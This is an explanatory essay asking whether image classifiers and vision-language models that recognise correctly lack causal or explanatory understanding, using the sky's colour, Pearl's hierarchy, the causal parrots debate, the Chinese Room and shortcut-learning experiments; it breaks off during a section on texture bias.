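# Do neural networks that recognise images correctly still lack explanatory reasoning?

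## What the claim says, with the colour of the sky as the worked case

Image recognition means identifying what a picture shows, including objects, their attributes and activities. Since the early 2010s the dominant method has been the deep neural network, a program with many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. These networks sort photographs, screen medical scans and help steer cars, but researchers have argued for years over whether they understand anything about what they recognise. A network can correctly label one picture "blue sky" and another "grey sky" without any account of what gives the sky its colour.

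Some of the best-known complaints have come from inside the field. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, argued in 2019 that the technique would fall short of its potential until it went beyond pattern recognition and learned more about cause and effect. The engineering magazine JPT paraphrased him as saying that it needed to start "asking why things happen". Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) write in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that, until shortly before then, AI researchers generally agreed that such systems do not understand their data as people do. Their examples include facial recognition software, which matches faces without understanding how a face belongs to a body or what an expression does in a conversation. Human understanding seems to them more like a compact scientific theory organised around causes.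 They wrote before networks that answer questions about pictures came into general use, and those networks changed what critics have to show.

People, too, commonly recognise things they cannot explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can apparently know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. Similarly, a network that correctly names the sky's colour but cannot explain it has made no error of recognition. If it lacks anything, it lacks an explanation, which would cover what caused the colour and what would have made it different.

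Whether a neural network that recognises images correctly lacks explanatory reasoning depends on the kind of network. An *image classifier* takes an image and outputs a probability for each label in a fixed list. It cannot output a reason, so the claim is true of it on its face, though something inside it might still function as a reason. A *vision-language model* takes images and text together and outputs text. That text can include a reason, often a good one, so the claim must be that the model produces the reason without understanding. Evidence about one kind of network does not automatically apply to the other.

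### What each network can output

An image enters a classifier as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. The network passes these through its layers in turn, and at each layer, in the plain account of Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, the details of single pixels give way to more complex representations. The last layer produces one raw score per label, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With z_k for the score of label k:

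p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the list has three labels, and a photograph gets scores of 4 for "blue sky", 2 for "grey sky" and 1 for "red sky". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

During training, people supply the correct label for each image, and the procedure computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to −log p for that label. Here it is 0.17 if the sky is blue and 2.17 if it is grey. The procedure then adjusts every connection strength slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many images. A lecture diagram by the computer scientist Trevor Darrell shows this arrangement as just an image, a network, a label and a loss. The penalty depends only on the probability of the right label, so the network can use anything in the pictures that raises that probability. This includes a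 *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the task is about, such as umbrellas in the street.

*Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) gives the label more weight than this. It starts from Wittgenstein's idea that language and vision share a boundary, treats a classifier's categories as a language that people have assigned to the machine, and concludes that stable, correct classification can be evidence that the model sees the object in a meaningful sense. Even on these premises, the causes of the sky's colour lie outside what a classifier with the three labels above can see, because it has terms for blue sky and grey sky but none for a droplet or a molecule. The weakest step in the argument is equating the machine's language with its list of labels, because the inner layers may represent a good deal that has no label.

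*VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) describes a vision-language model as a visual encoder joined to a large language model, and likens the encoder to the eyes and the language model to the brain. Usually, the encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted vectors and the user's question to produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers typically train the language model first, to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and then train the joined system on captioned images and on questions and answers about images. Some mix images and text from the start.

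That history makes a correct explanation of the sky's colour hard to interpret. Smith (2005) remarks in *Human color vision and the unsaturated blue color of the daytime sky* that physics textbooks at all levels ask why the sky is blue and answer the question. A large collection of text will therefore contain the answer many times. The model needs the picture only to establish that the sky is blue, and a user who asks "why is the sky blue?" has already supplied that. A *language prior* is the answer that a question's wording makes likely before the model receives any image. The prior is correct here, so a correct explanation could come from the prior alone.

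### The physics of a blue sky and a grey one

In this example, recognition supplies one word, "blue". The explanation begins with sunlight, which contains all the visible wavelengths, from about 400 nanometres (violet) to 700 (red). Air consists mainly of nitrogen and oxygen molecules, which are far smaller than any of those wavelengths. A passing light wave makes the electrons in a molecule oscillate, and they radiate light in all directions. The radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of the frequency, as *A Spectrum of Skies* explains. Frequency is inversely proportional to wavelength, so the scattering is proportional to 1/λ⁴, where λ is the wavelength. Physicists call this Rayleigh scattering.

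The law implies that air scatters blue light at 450 nanometres (650/450)⁴, or about 4.4, times as strongly as red light at 650. A person looking at the sky away from the sun sees scattered light, which is therefore rich in short wavelengths.

Violet light at 400 nanometres scatters about 1.6 times as strongly as blue light at 450, and Smith observes that the argument so far could just as well lead us to call the sky violet. Atmospheric Optics' *Why is the sky blue?* explains that the sky is not violet because sunlight is weaker in violet than in blue and the eye is less sensitive to violet.

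The sky's colour depends partly on the viewer's retina, and Smith works out this contribution in detail. Human colour vision relies on three types of cone cell, with peak sensitivities near 570, 543 and 442 nanometres. Each type adds up the light that reaches it, weighted by its sensitivity at each wavelength, and the three totals determine the colour a person sees. Different spectra look identical if they produce the same totals. Smith therefore searched for a mixture of white light and a single wavelength that would match skylight, apart from overall brightness. The one solution he found was white light mixed with blue light of 474 nanometres for the theoretical spectrum, or 476 for a measured one. In his proposed classroom demonstration, the white beam has about one and a half times the power of the blue beam, which fits the paleness of the daytime sky.

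Cloud drops are too large for the 1/λ⁴ law to apply. Colorado State University's *Atmospheric Optics*, a set of lecture notes, gives their size as roughly 5 to 50 micrometres, some ten to a hundred times the wavelength of visible light. Drops of that size scatter all visible wavelengths about equally, so the light leaving a cloud has nearly the same mixture of colours as the sunlight that entered it and looks white. A thick cloud scatters and absorbs more of the sunlight on its way down, so less white light reaches a person underneath and the cloud looks grey or dark, while a passenger in an aircraft above sees the same cloud as bright white.

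One label can also cover different causes. Smith restricts his account to the sky overhead on a clear day with the sun well up, because at sunset and twilight absorption by ozone becomes a major cause of the blue. *Revisiting the question "Why is the sky blue?"* (Lange, Rozanov and von Savigny, 2023) revisits the textbook answer and Edward Hulburt's 1953 work on how much of the colour Rayleigh scattering accounts for. A classifier can correctly label both a noon and a twilight photograph "blue sky", although the correct explanations differ.

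### Four questions about the same picture

The example yields four questions of rising difficulty:

1. What colour is the sky?
2. Why is it that colour?
3. Why is it blue rather than grey?
4. What colour would it be if the droplets, or the atmosphere, were different?

A label is enough to say what colour the sky is. Explaining why it is blue takes more, but a memorised sentence on Rayleigh scattering will pass. Explaining why it is blue rather than grey is harder to do from memory, because the sun, the human eye and the molecules that scatter blue light are all still there when the sky is cloudy. A good answer has to identify the cloud droplets as the difference and say why their size matters.

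Questions about what would happen if conditions changed test an explanation most thoroughly, since the questioner can choose cases that textbooks do not cover. If the air fills with dust or moisture, the blue fades towards a milky white, according to Atmospheric Optics. If another gas replaced nitrogen, the sky would stay blue unless that gas absorbed visible light, as chlorine does. If the droplets in a thin cloud shrank far below the wavelength of light, the cloud should look bluish. The Colorado State notes give students a similar case to consider, cigarette smoke, which often looks bluish as it rises but white when exhaled. The usual answer is that the particles take up water in the mouth and grow.

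A much thicker atmosphere would make the sky whiter. The horizon already looks whiter because we see it through far more air, and blue light scatters so many times along that path that it no longer outshines the longer wavelengths. Someone who has learned only that air scatters blue light might expect a deeper blue, because that rule is too incomplete to handle cases like this.

Smith asks his readers about a planet with the Earth's atmosphere that orbits a red giant star at 2,500 kelvin. The scattering law stays the same, but the star emits little blue. Planck's formula for the light of a hot body puts the star's output at 450 nanometres at about an eighth of its output at 650. Air scatters the shorter wavelength about 4.4 times as strongly, so the skylight has only about half as much blue as red, and the planet's sky would be a pale, yellowish white. For the Sun, the same calculation gives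 nearly five times as much blue as red.

Philosophers use the blue sky to illustrate what it means to understand why something happens. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa imagines Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and her first-year student Bill. Both understand why the sky is blue, though Bill grasps a tiny fraction of what Susan does. Khalifa holds that the cause in an explanation must make a difference to the effect, by which he mostly means that the effect would have been different if the cause had been. For example, if blue light had a longer wavelength, the sky would be another colour. On that reading, questions about what would change come close to testing for a grasp of the explanation itself. A network that missed the role of ozone might still understand the sky's colour as well as Bill does, so whoever designs a test has to decide whether to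 require Bill's level of understanding or Susan's.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. *Association* concerns how likely one observation is given another. For example, if the street in a picture is wet, how likely is the sky to be grey? Anyone with enough photographs can estimate this probability, written P(grey | wet), by counting.

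An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, as when a cleaning lorry hoses down a street. Pearl writes the probability that the sky is grey after this intervention as P(grey | do(wet)). It equals P(grey), because wetting the street does not change the sky, even though wet streets and grey skies often appear together in the photographs.

A *counterfactual* concerns how a particular case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. For example, the sky over this street was grey at noon, and we want to know what colour it would have been if the air had held no droplets. Pearl's method has three steps: infer the unstated facts of the case from what happened (the sun was up, the air held no smoke), change the one thing in question, and work out the result. Here the result is a blue sky. For a photograph taken at midnight, the same change would leave the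 sky black.

A softmax classifier estimates P(label | image), which is an association, and an association is enough to answer what colour the sky is. Asking what happens when the droplets shrink is a question about an intervention, and asking it about the sky in one photograph makes it a counterfactual. Answering either reliably takes a *causal model*, a representation of what causes what that can be used to predict the effect of a change. Associations alone do not in general determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals. This limit matters for any network trained only on observed pictures and text.

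### Explanation of what, and for whom

"The network cannot explain" is ambiguous. So far, explanation has meant explaining the scene, in this case what causes the sky's colour. An engineer is more likely to want to know what in the image or the training data produced the network's output. Sheldon Fernandez, chief executive of the start-up DarwinAI, told BigDATAwire (2018) about a client whose self-driving cars would suddenly turn left when the sky was a certain colour. After months of debugging, the client traced the fault to training in the Nevada desert under a sky of that tint. The story comes from a company with an interest in the problem, but it illustrates the difference, because the training explains why the cars turned left but not why the Nevada sky had that tint.

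Vision-language models blur the distinction because one sentence can serve as an explanation of both the scene and the model's answer. A model asked why it called a sky grey may reply that thick cloud covers the scene. That may correctly explain the sky's colour. It is also a *rationale*, the reason a model gives for its own answer, and a rationale is *faithful* only if it reports what actually produced the answer. If the model answered "grey" because of umbrellas on the pavement, its rationale is unfaithful even if cloud did make the sky grey.

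Scientists may also want to learn from a network why the weather behaves as it does. Beisbart (2025) discusses this in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, starting with a set of networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to predict four weather variables across the globe, with almost no meteorology built in. The forecasts of an ensemble of 32 were only slightly worse than those of a state-of-the-art conventional model. Beisbart argues that to understand from such a forecast why a storm occurred, a person must have an explanation that is true or at least fits the central data. The person must also accept the explanation with justification and be able to draw inferences from it.

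The attempt usually fails at the start, because the network would have to contain an explanation and scientists typically do not know whether it does. Beisbart allows that scientists can still extract explanatory information by investigating further. He explicitly leaves open whether networks themselves understand, so his doubts are not evidence that networks recognise without understanding.

His survey supplies a useful checklist for that claim. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why p is true correctly believes that q explains p and has six abilities. Four are following someone else's explanation, giving one in their own words, concluding p from q, and supplying q when told p. The other two are making the last two inferences for facts similar but not identical to p and q. A model that returns the textbook paragraph about the sky has shown that it can supply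 q when told p, and perhaps not much more. The droplet and red-giant questions test the inferences about similar facts.

### Two accounts of understanding

Suppose a model answers all four questions correctly, including a long run of unfamiliar changes. Whether it understands the sky's colour depends on what understanding consists in. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main kinds of answer. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as representations or algorithms that capture how the parts of the target depend on one another. On an *ability-based* account, it consists in what the system can do, such as making predictions, solving problems and answering counterfactual questions.

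The paper illustrates the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%, because the formula ignores air friction, which affected the observed distances. A scientist whom the paper calls Dr Benchmark considers test performance at least part of understanding, and ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode considers performance indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because it represents how distance depends on time, which the table contains at best implicitly.

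Someone who holds an ability-based account can still disagree with Dr Benchmark. For the distance after 1.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 11 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry. If the ability in question includes handling new cases, EQUATION also performs better.

A similar pair of programs could answer questions about the colour of the sky. One stores answers to textbook questions, and the other applies the scattering law to any source of light. For a clear sky at noon, the first program answers "blue", while the second favours violet because the scattering law alone leaves out the eye, much as EQUATION leaves out friction. Under the red giant, the first program has no answer or returns "blue" again, while the second comes close to the right result. A test made up of familiar questions would rank the first program higher, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about explanation.

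Both accounts have problems. Dr Decode has to say which internal properties count, and the methods for detecting them often rely on correlations and can be unreliable. A representation that has no effect on behaviour is also a poor candidate for understanding. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. On the ability-based account, more than one general ability could produce the same finite set of right answers. Developers may also have optimised a system for the test used to measure its ability.

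Some philosophers would also set a requirement about the system's history. Chen and colleagues describe a system trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, that outputs "class 949" for a picture. The number refers to strawberries because the training images with that label showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. By the same reasoning, a model trained on pictures of skies has a more direct link to skies than one trained only on text about them. Others would require subjective experience, which has no widely accepted measure.

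Real networks may not fit either imaginary program. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether an enormous system of statistical correlations could produce abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding, and whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts. On an ability-based account, a vision-language model with such abilities would understand, but on a model-based account, someone would still have to find out what was inside it. Nobody can put the four questions to an image classifier in words. Experimenters can change the picture and record what happens to the label, but to learn more, they have to examine the layers.

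## What theory says about learning causes from images and text

Some critics think they can settle the question without examining any particular network, because of the way networks learn. Their argument goes like this:

1. A network that learns only from observed examples can learn, at most, which things occur together and how often.
2. Different causal models can produce exactly the same pattern of co-occurrence.
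3. Those models give different answers about what would happen if something changed.
4. Explaining why something happened requires knowing, at least roughly, what would have happened if something had been different.

So such a network has no basis for preferring the right explanation to a wrong one. Pearl (2018) similarly described seven tasks that he said systems that learn by association cannot do. The link between explaining and knowing what would change comes from accounts like Khalifa's, so anyone who accepts such an account can only object to another part of the argument.

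### The causal hierarchy theorem

A mathematical proof supports the claims about causal models. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes the world with a *structural causal model*. This consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its causes, and probabilities for the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Anyone who has the whole model can answer any question about association, intervention or counterfactuals.

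According to the theorem, for almost every model, complete knowledge of the associations alone is not enough to work out the effects of some interventions, and complete knowledge of the effects of interventions is not enough to work out some counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the theorem holds even with unlimited data.

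A small example shows why. Suppose that 40% of the photographs in a large collection show a grey sky. People have umbrellas up in 80% of the grey pictures and in 10% of the others. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Umbrellas | No umbrellas |
|---|---|---|
| Grey sky | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Not grey | 0.06 | 0.54 |

In one causal model of these pictures, grey skies cause people to put up umbrellas. The sky is grey with probability 0.4, and people put up umbrellas with probability 0.8 if it is grey and 0.1 if it isn't.

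In a rival model, umbrellas cause grey skies. People put up umbrellas with probability 0.38, the total of the first column. The sky then turns grey with probability 0.32/0.38, or about 0.84, if umbrellas are up, and 0.08/0.62, or about 0.13, if they aren't. Umbrellas don't really affect the weather, but this model produces the same four numbers, so even unlimited photographs of this kind would not count against it.

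If everyone were forced to put up an umbrella, the probability of grey skies, P(grey | do(umbrellas)), would stay at 0.4 if grey skies bring out umbrellas, but rise to 0.84 if umbrellas bring grey skies. A network that fits the photographs perfectly will also give 0.84 for a picture that shows umbrellas but not the sky. That is correct for an ordinary photograph but wrong for a street where a film crew has handed out the umbrellas.

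The error can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug: 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, while 40% would survive if nobody took it. The drug looks good because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this example only people with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom.

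An experiment would reveal the drug's average effect, but not whether a particular patient died because of it. If a trial finds no effect on average, the drug may do nothing, or it may save as many patients as it kills.

The theorem limits what data alone can determine. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a note that it is not a general impossibility result, and much of their field studies how to combine observations with assumptions to reach causal conclusions. Here, the single assumption that umbrellas don't affect the weather rules out the rival model and gives the answer 0.4. The critics' argument therefore depends on whether a network could have acquired such an assumption.

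### What text adds

Pearl has changed his mind about whether AI programs are confined to association. When Dana Mackenzie, who wrote *The Book of Why* with him, asked him about this in Amstat News (2023), Pearl answered that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and that text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

Some text reports interventions, such as a trial in which doctors gave half the patients a drug. Other text states causes directly, for example that people put up umbrellas because they expect rain. The LessWrong discussion *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* adds that records of people acting contain causal information, because they can show what someone knew, what they did and what happened as a result.

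A model trained on text learns which things occur together, but these include questions about causes and their correct answers. The first step of the argument may therefore be true of such a model, but the conclusion does not follow. The argument still mostly applies to a classifier that learns only from photographs and labels, although the network's design may supply some assumptions. Models trained on captioned images fall between these two cases, depending on how often the captions mention causes.

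### The causal parrots dispute

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text provides a "loop hole" in the theorem, but deny that a model using it understands causes. Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. A learner could infer this from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, or read it in Wikipedia. They suggest that by understanding we mean learning from the measurements, which reading the article does not involve.

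They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. To prove this, they would have to find the source of the causal facts in the training text and show that giving those facts as answers reduced the error most. They concede that both are infeasible or extremely hard, so they could check only whether models gave correct causal answers.

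GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", while GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 scored 61% and GPT-4 scored 92%. Zečević and colleagues suspected that these questions were in GPT-4's training data, since an earlier version of their paper was already online.

One of their smaller tests doesn't fit the conjecture well. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about invented words, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Ordinary text doesn't contain facts about what a Quab causes, so the model had probably applied a general pattern, though a simple one, to new terms rather than reciting a stored fact.

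The contrast between measuring and reading would also rule out much human understanding. Most people who know why the sky is blue read it or heard it from a teacher, and Khalifa's first-year student probably did too. If he understands, then learning from text doesn't rule out understanding. A better test is whether the learner can use the statement in cases the text didn't cover.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their network learned only by imitating records of an expert, who faced a new causal system of five variables, A to E, in every episode. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximise a chosen variable. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then asked the network to maximise E in systems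 where D was the main influence on E. It scored close to the maximum, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules based on correlation.

The network had never seen D affect E, so it had learned a way to discover causes rather than memorising this one. The paper also reports that a language model trained only to predict the next word could extend strategies for experimenting, given a few worked examples with explanations. But the five-variable network needed to intervene on the variables during the test, not just observe them. A vision-language model with one photograph of a cloudy street cannot remove the droplets and look again, so it must rely on causal knowledge it already has.

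Other evidence favours the parrot view. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models handle causal questions about common knowledge well but struggle to discover new causal knowledge or estimate specific causal quantities. Its test uses texts published after the models were released, which reduces the chance that they had memorised the answers. The paper concludes that the models mostly reuse causal knowledge from their training text.

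*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions from formal causal models and computes the answers by Pearl's rules. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on it. When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing all the given probabilities made the correct answer impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs fell from 100% to about 0% when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

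The researchers also trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it averaged 87%. They conclude that the frontier models most likely learned the generator's quirks from copies of CLadder in their training data.

Common sense might explain some of the success on incomplete questions about familiar things, but it can't easily explain the effect of deleting "hard". The frontier models also scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, where guessing would give about 50%. The random forest scored 79%, so CounterBench also has superficial patterns, which the frontier models evidently didn't exploit.

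These results are good evidence that models do not reliably carry out formal causal reasoning on unfamiliar problems in text. They are weaker evidence about whether models can explain a familiar scene, where they can draw on causes that people have described many times. So the parrot view looks too strong as a claim about everything such models can learn, but it describes much of what they have done on causal tests.

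### Recognising patterns and building models

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017) contrasted two views of learning. One treats learning as pattern recognition, in which the learner looks for features that predict a label or a value. The other treats it as building a model of how the observations came about, which the learner can then use to explain them, imagine alternatives and plan. They argued that people build models, starting from an early understanding of physical objects and other minds, and that machines should do the same. They pointed to a captioning network that named the main objects in a picture but missed the physical forces and the people's mental states.

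In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba draws the harsher conclusion that neural networks will never plan or reason properly. He imagines two machines, much like LOOK-UP and EQUATION, that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One has learned from examples and finds the most similar sum in its memory, while the other applies the rules of arithmetic and can explain the result. Saba considers neural networks to be machines of the first kind.

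His evidence includes the failure of GPT-4o and o1 on a sliding-tile puzzle, but newer models have since replaced both, and two models can't support a claim about all networks. He also assumes what he needs to show. A network trained on examples might store them, or it might learn a procedure that works for new sums, and we can't tell which from the training method alone. Lake and colleagues' distinction is more useful for asking what a network has learned than for dividing machines into kinds.

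### When adapting requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent needs a causal model to perform well. An agent here is any system that chooses an action or answer in pursuit of a goal. It observes part of its environment, learns what has changed there, and makes a choice that earns a score. Its *regret* is how far its average score falls below the best possible average.

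Suppose the agent has zero regret under every change of a certain kind, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a set amount, and under every random mixture of those changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, an observer could then reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices alone. The model would cover every variable that influences the score, including ones the agent never sees. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has an error that grows roughly in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to work out good choices.

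The umbrella example shows roughly how the proof works. An agent bets on whether the sky is grey, without seeing it, and scores a point for being right. It is told that someone has forced all the umbrellas open. A bet on "not grey" fits the model in which grey skies bring out umbrellas, while a bet on "grey" fits the rival model, in which open umbrellas make the sky grey.

To find the probabilities, an observer needs to use mixtures of changes. If the agent is told that someone will turn the sky grey with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, the chance of grey becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.4. A perfect agent switches its bet from "not grey" to "grey" when this chance reaches one half, which happens when q is 1/6. An observer who didn't know the 0.4 could try different values of q to find the switching point, then use it to calculate the 0.4.

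The theorem applies to an image classifier only if the task meets its assumptions. One is that the agent's choice must not affect its score by changing the environment, and labelling a picture meets this. Another is that the best policy must depend on the environment. If every picture shows the sky plainly, the best policy is always to report the visible colour, regardless of any droplets or umbrellas. A classifier could follow that policy perfectly with no causal model of the weather, so the theorem would not apply. The theorem becomes relevant when the picture leaves the answer uncertain and the classifier has to rely on other cues.

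In those cases, the classifier would have to perform well under every relevant change, and its training may not make that possible. Richens and Everitt discuss a classifier whose labels cause the features in its data. For example, a grey sky causes people to carry umbrellas. Labelled examples from a single environment generally don't show the direction of causation, so they can't guarantee good performance when that environment changes. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect ordinary classifiers to fail in new conditions than to think they have causal knowledge.

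A vision-language model can also learn from text, which can supply the missing causal direction. However, its answers can change what a user does next, and Richens and Everitt's original theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's choice affects the score by changing the environment. They expected to be able to remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title announces the result "even under mediation", the case they had excluded. The theorem's requirement of good performance under a very wide range of changes is harder to meet, and a high score on a fixed set of pictures doesn't show that a model meets it.

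Even an agent that met every condition might not understand in the sense some philosophers require. Richens and Everitt claim that its policy contains the same information as a causal model. A table listing the best choice for every possible change would contain that information too, so Dr Decode would still want to examine how the agent makes its choices.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle's argument against machine understanding would apply however well a network performed. In the late 1970s, researchers at Yale told him that their programs understood simple stories, because the programs could answer questions such as why Jack went up the hill. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols people pass in. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols are stories and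 questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, even though he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that following formal rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, and since that is all a program does, no program understands anything just by running.

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) extends this argument to neural networks and to the causal models that Pearl recommends. Both are computations, so Searle could in principle carry out either by hand. If the argument works, a program that correctly applies Pearl's three steps to the grey sky understands no more than a classifier does.

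The best-known objection, the *systems reply*, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book and the papers. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't know Chinese. Bishop adds that Searle might respond suitably to a joke in Chinese but would never find the joke funny.

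Neither answer refutes the reply, because both appeal to what Searle understands or feels. The reply's defenders say that the understanding belongs to a larger system, which might not share its states with the man who carries out the steps. They still need to explain why the larger system understands, and they can't do that by pointing only to its good answers unless they assume that behaviour is sufficient for understanding.

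No test of behaviour could settle the dispute, since Searle stipulates that his Chinese room passes every such test, including questions about red giants and shrinking droplets. Wrong answers wouldn't support his argument, because they don't follow from it. Bishop nevertheless cites behavioural failures, such as Siri putting a "liter of books" on a shopping list, and predicts that machines without understanding will not transfer knowledge smoothly between domains. That prediction needs separate support, because the man in the room would transfer knowledge smoothly if the rules were good enough.

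The argument is also too general to support the claim that networks can recognise but not explain. If it is sound, a network understands the label "blue sky" no better than it understands Rayleigh scattering.

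## Experiments on whether classifiers give correct labels for the right reasons

Experiments can show what a classifier's label depends on, though none could answer Searle. A researcher changes one thing in a picture, such as the background, without changing the object, and records whether the label changes. If a network correctly labels a cow on grass but not the same cow on a beach, its label depended partly on the grass.

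Researchers often call a correct answer reached for the wrong reason a *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture. Counting Hans's correct answers could not have revealed that he relied on these cues.

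### How a shortcut arises

Suppose a classifier trains on the earlier collection of photographs, in which umbrellas usually accompany a grey sky. If it ignores the pictures and always gives "grey" a probability of 0.4, the share of photographs with grey skies, its average cross-entropy loss is about 0.67. If it bases its output only on whether it detects an umbrella, the loss falls to about 0.40. Training therefore strengthens the connections that detect umbrellas. The resulting labels are right for 86% of the photographs, but only 40% of the time on streets where a film crew has handed out the umbrellas.

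Training also rewards looking at the sky itself, because that would lower the loss further. But once one cue has made the loss small, finding another can lower it only a little more. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

They demonstrated the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. The training pictures could be sorted by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in them showed that people meant shape. The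 network's design also mattered. A *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have relied on position in this way.

Developers usually test a classifier on pictures randomly set aside from the training collection. A classifier that relies on a shortcut passes this test because the shortcut predicts the label equally well in both sets. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and much of its accuracy came from combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. According to Dartmouth Health, networks learned to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans.

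The cars that turned left when the sky was a certain colour would be another example, but the only evidence for them is what the company executive told BigDATAwire in 2018.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

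The researchers measured the problem using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Nobody frames these pictures, and each camera's background hardly changes. The researchers took 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from ten of them. They tested it on images taken on other days at the same ten places, and on images from nine new places. Excluding empty frames, it mislabelled 19% of the images from familiar places and 41% of those from new ones. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

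Cropping each image to a box around the animal removed most of the background. The error rates fell to 8% in the ten places used for training and 20% in new places, so the classifier still made mistakes more than twice as often in new places. The boxes still contained some background, and lighting and cameras also varied from place to place. The experiment therefore shows that some of what the classifier had learned was specific to the ten places, but not exactly which features caused the errors.

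Training on more photographs of the same places barely improved accuracy on cropped images from new places, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images and 83.4% with all of them. Performance dropped less in new places for networks that had to locate the animals, with a standard detection score falling from about 77% to 71%. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same photographs, along with others from the Serengeti, to test recognition across regions.

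### Texture and shape

A classifier can go wrong by relying too much on a feature of the object itself, such as an elephant's skin, as well as on background such as the grass around a cow. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to give one object the surface of another. When ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, was shown an ordinary picture of a cat, it assigned a probability of 71% to "tabby cat". When the cat had an elephant's skin, the network assigned 64% to "Indian elephant".

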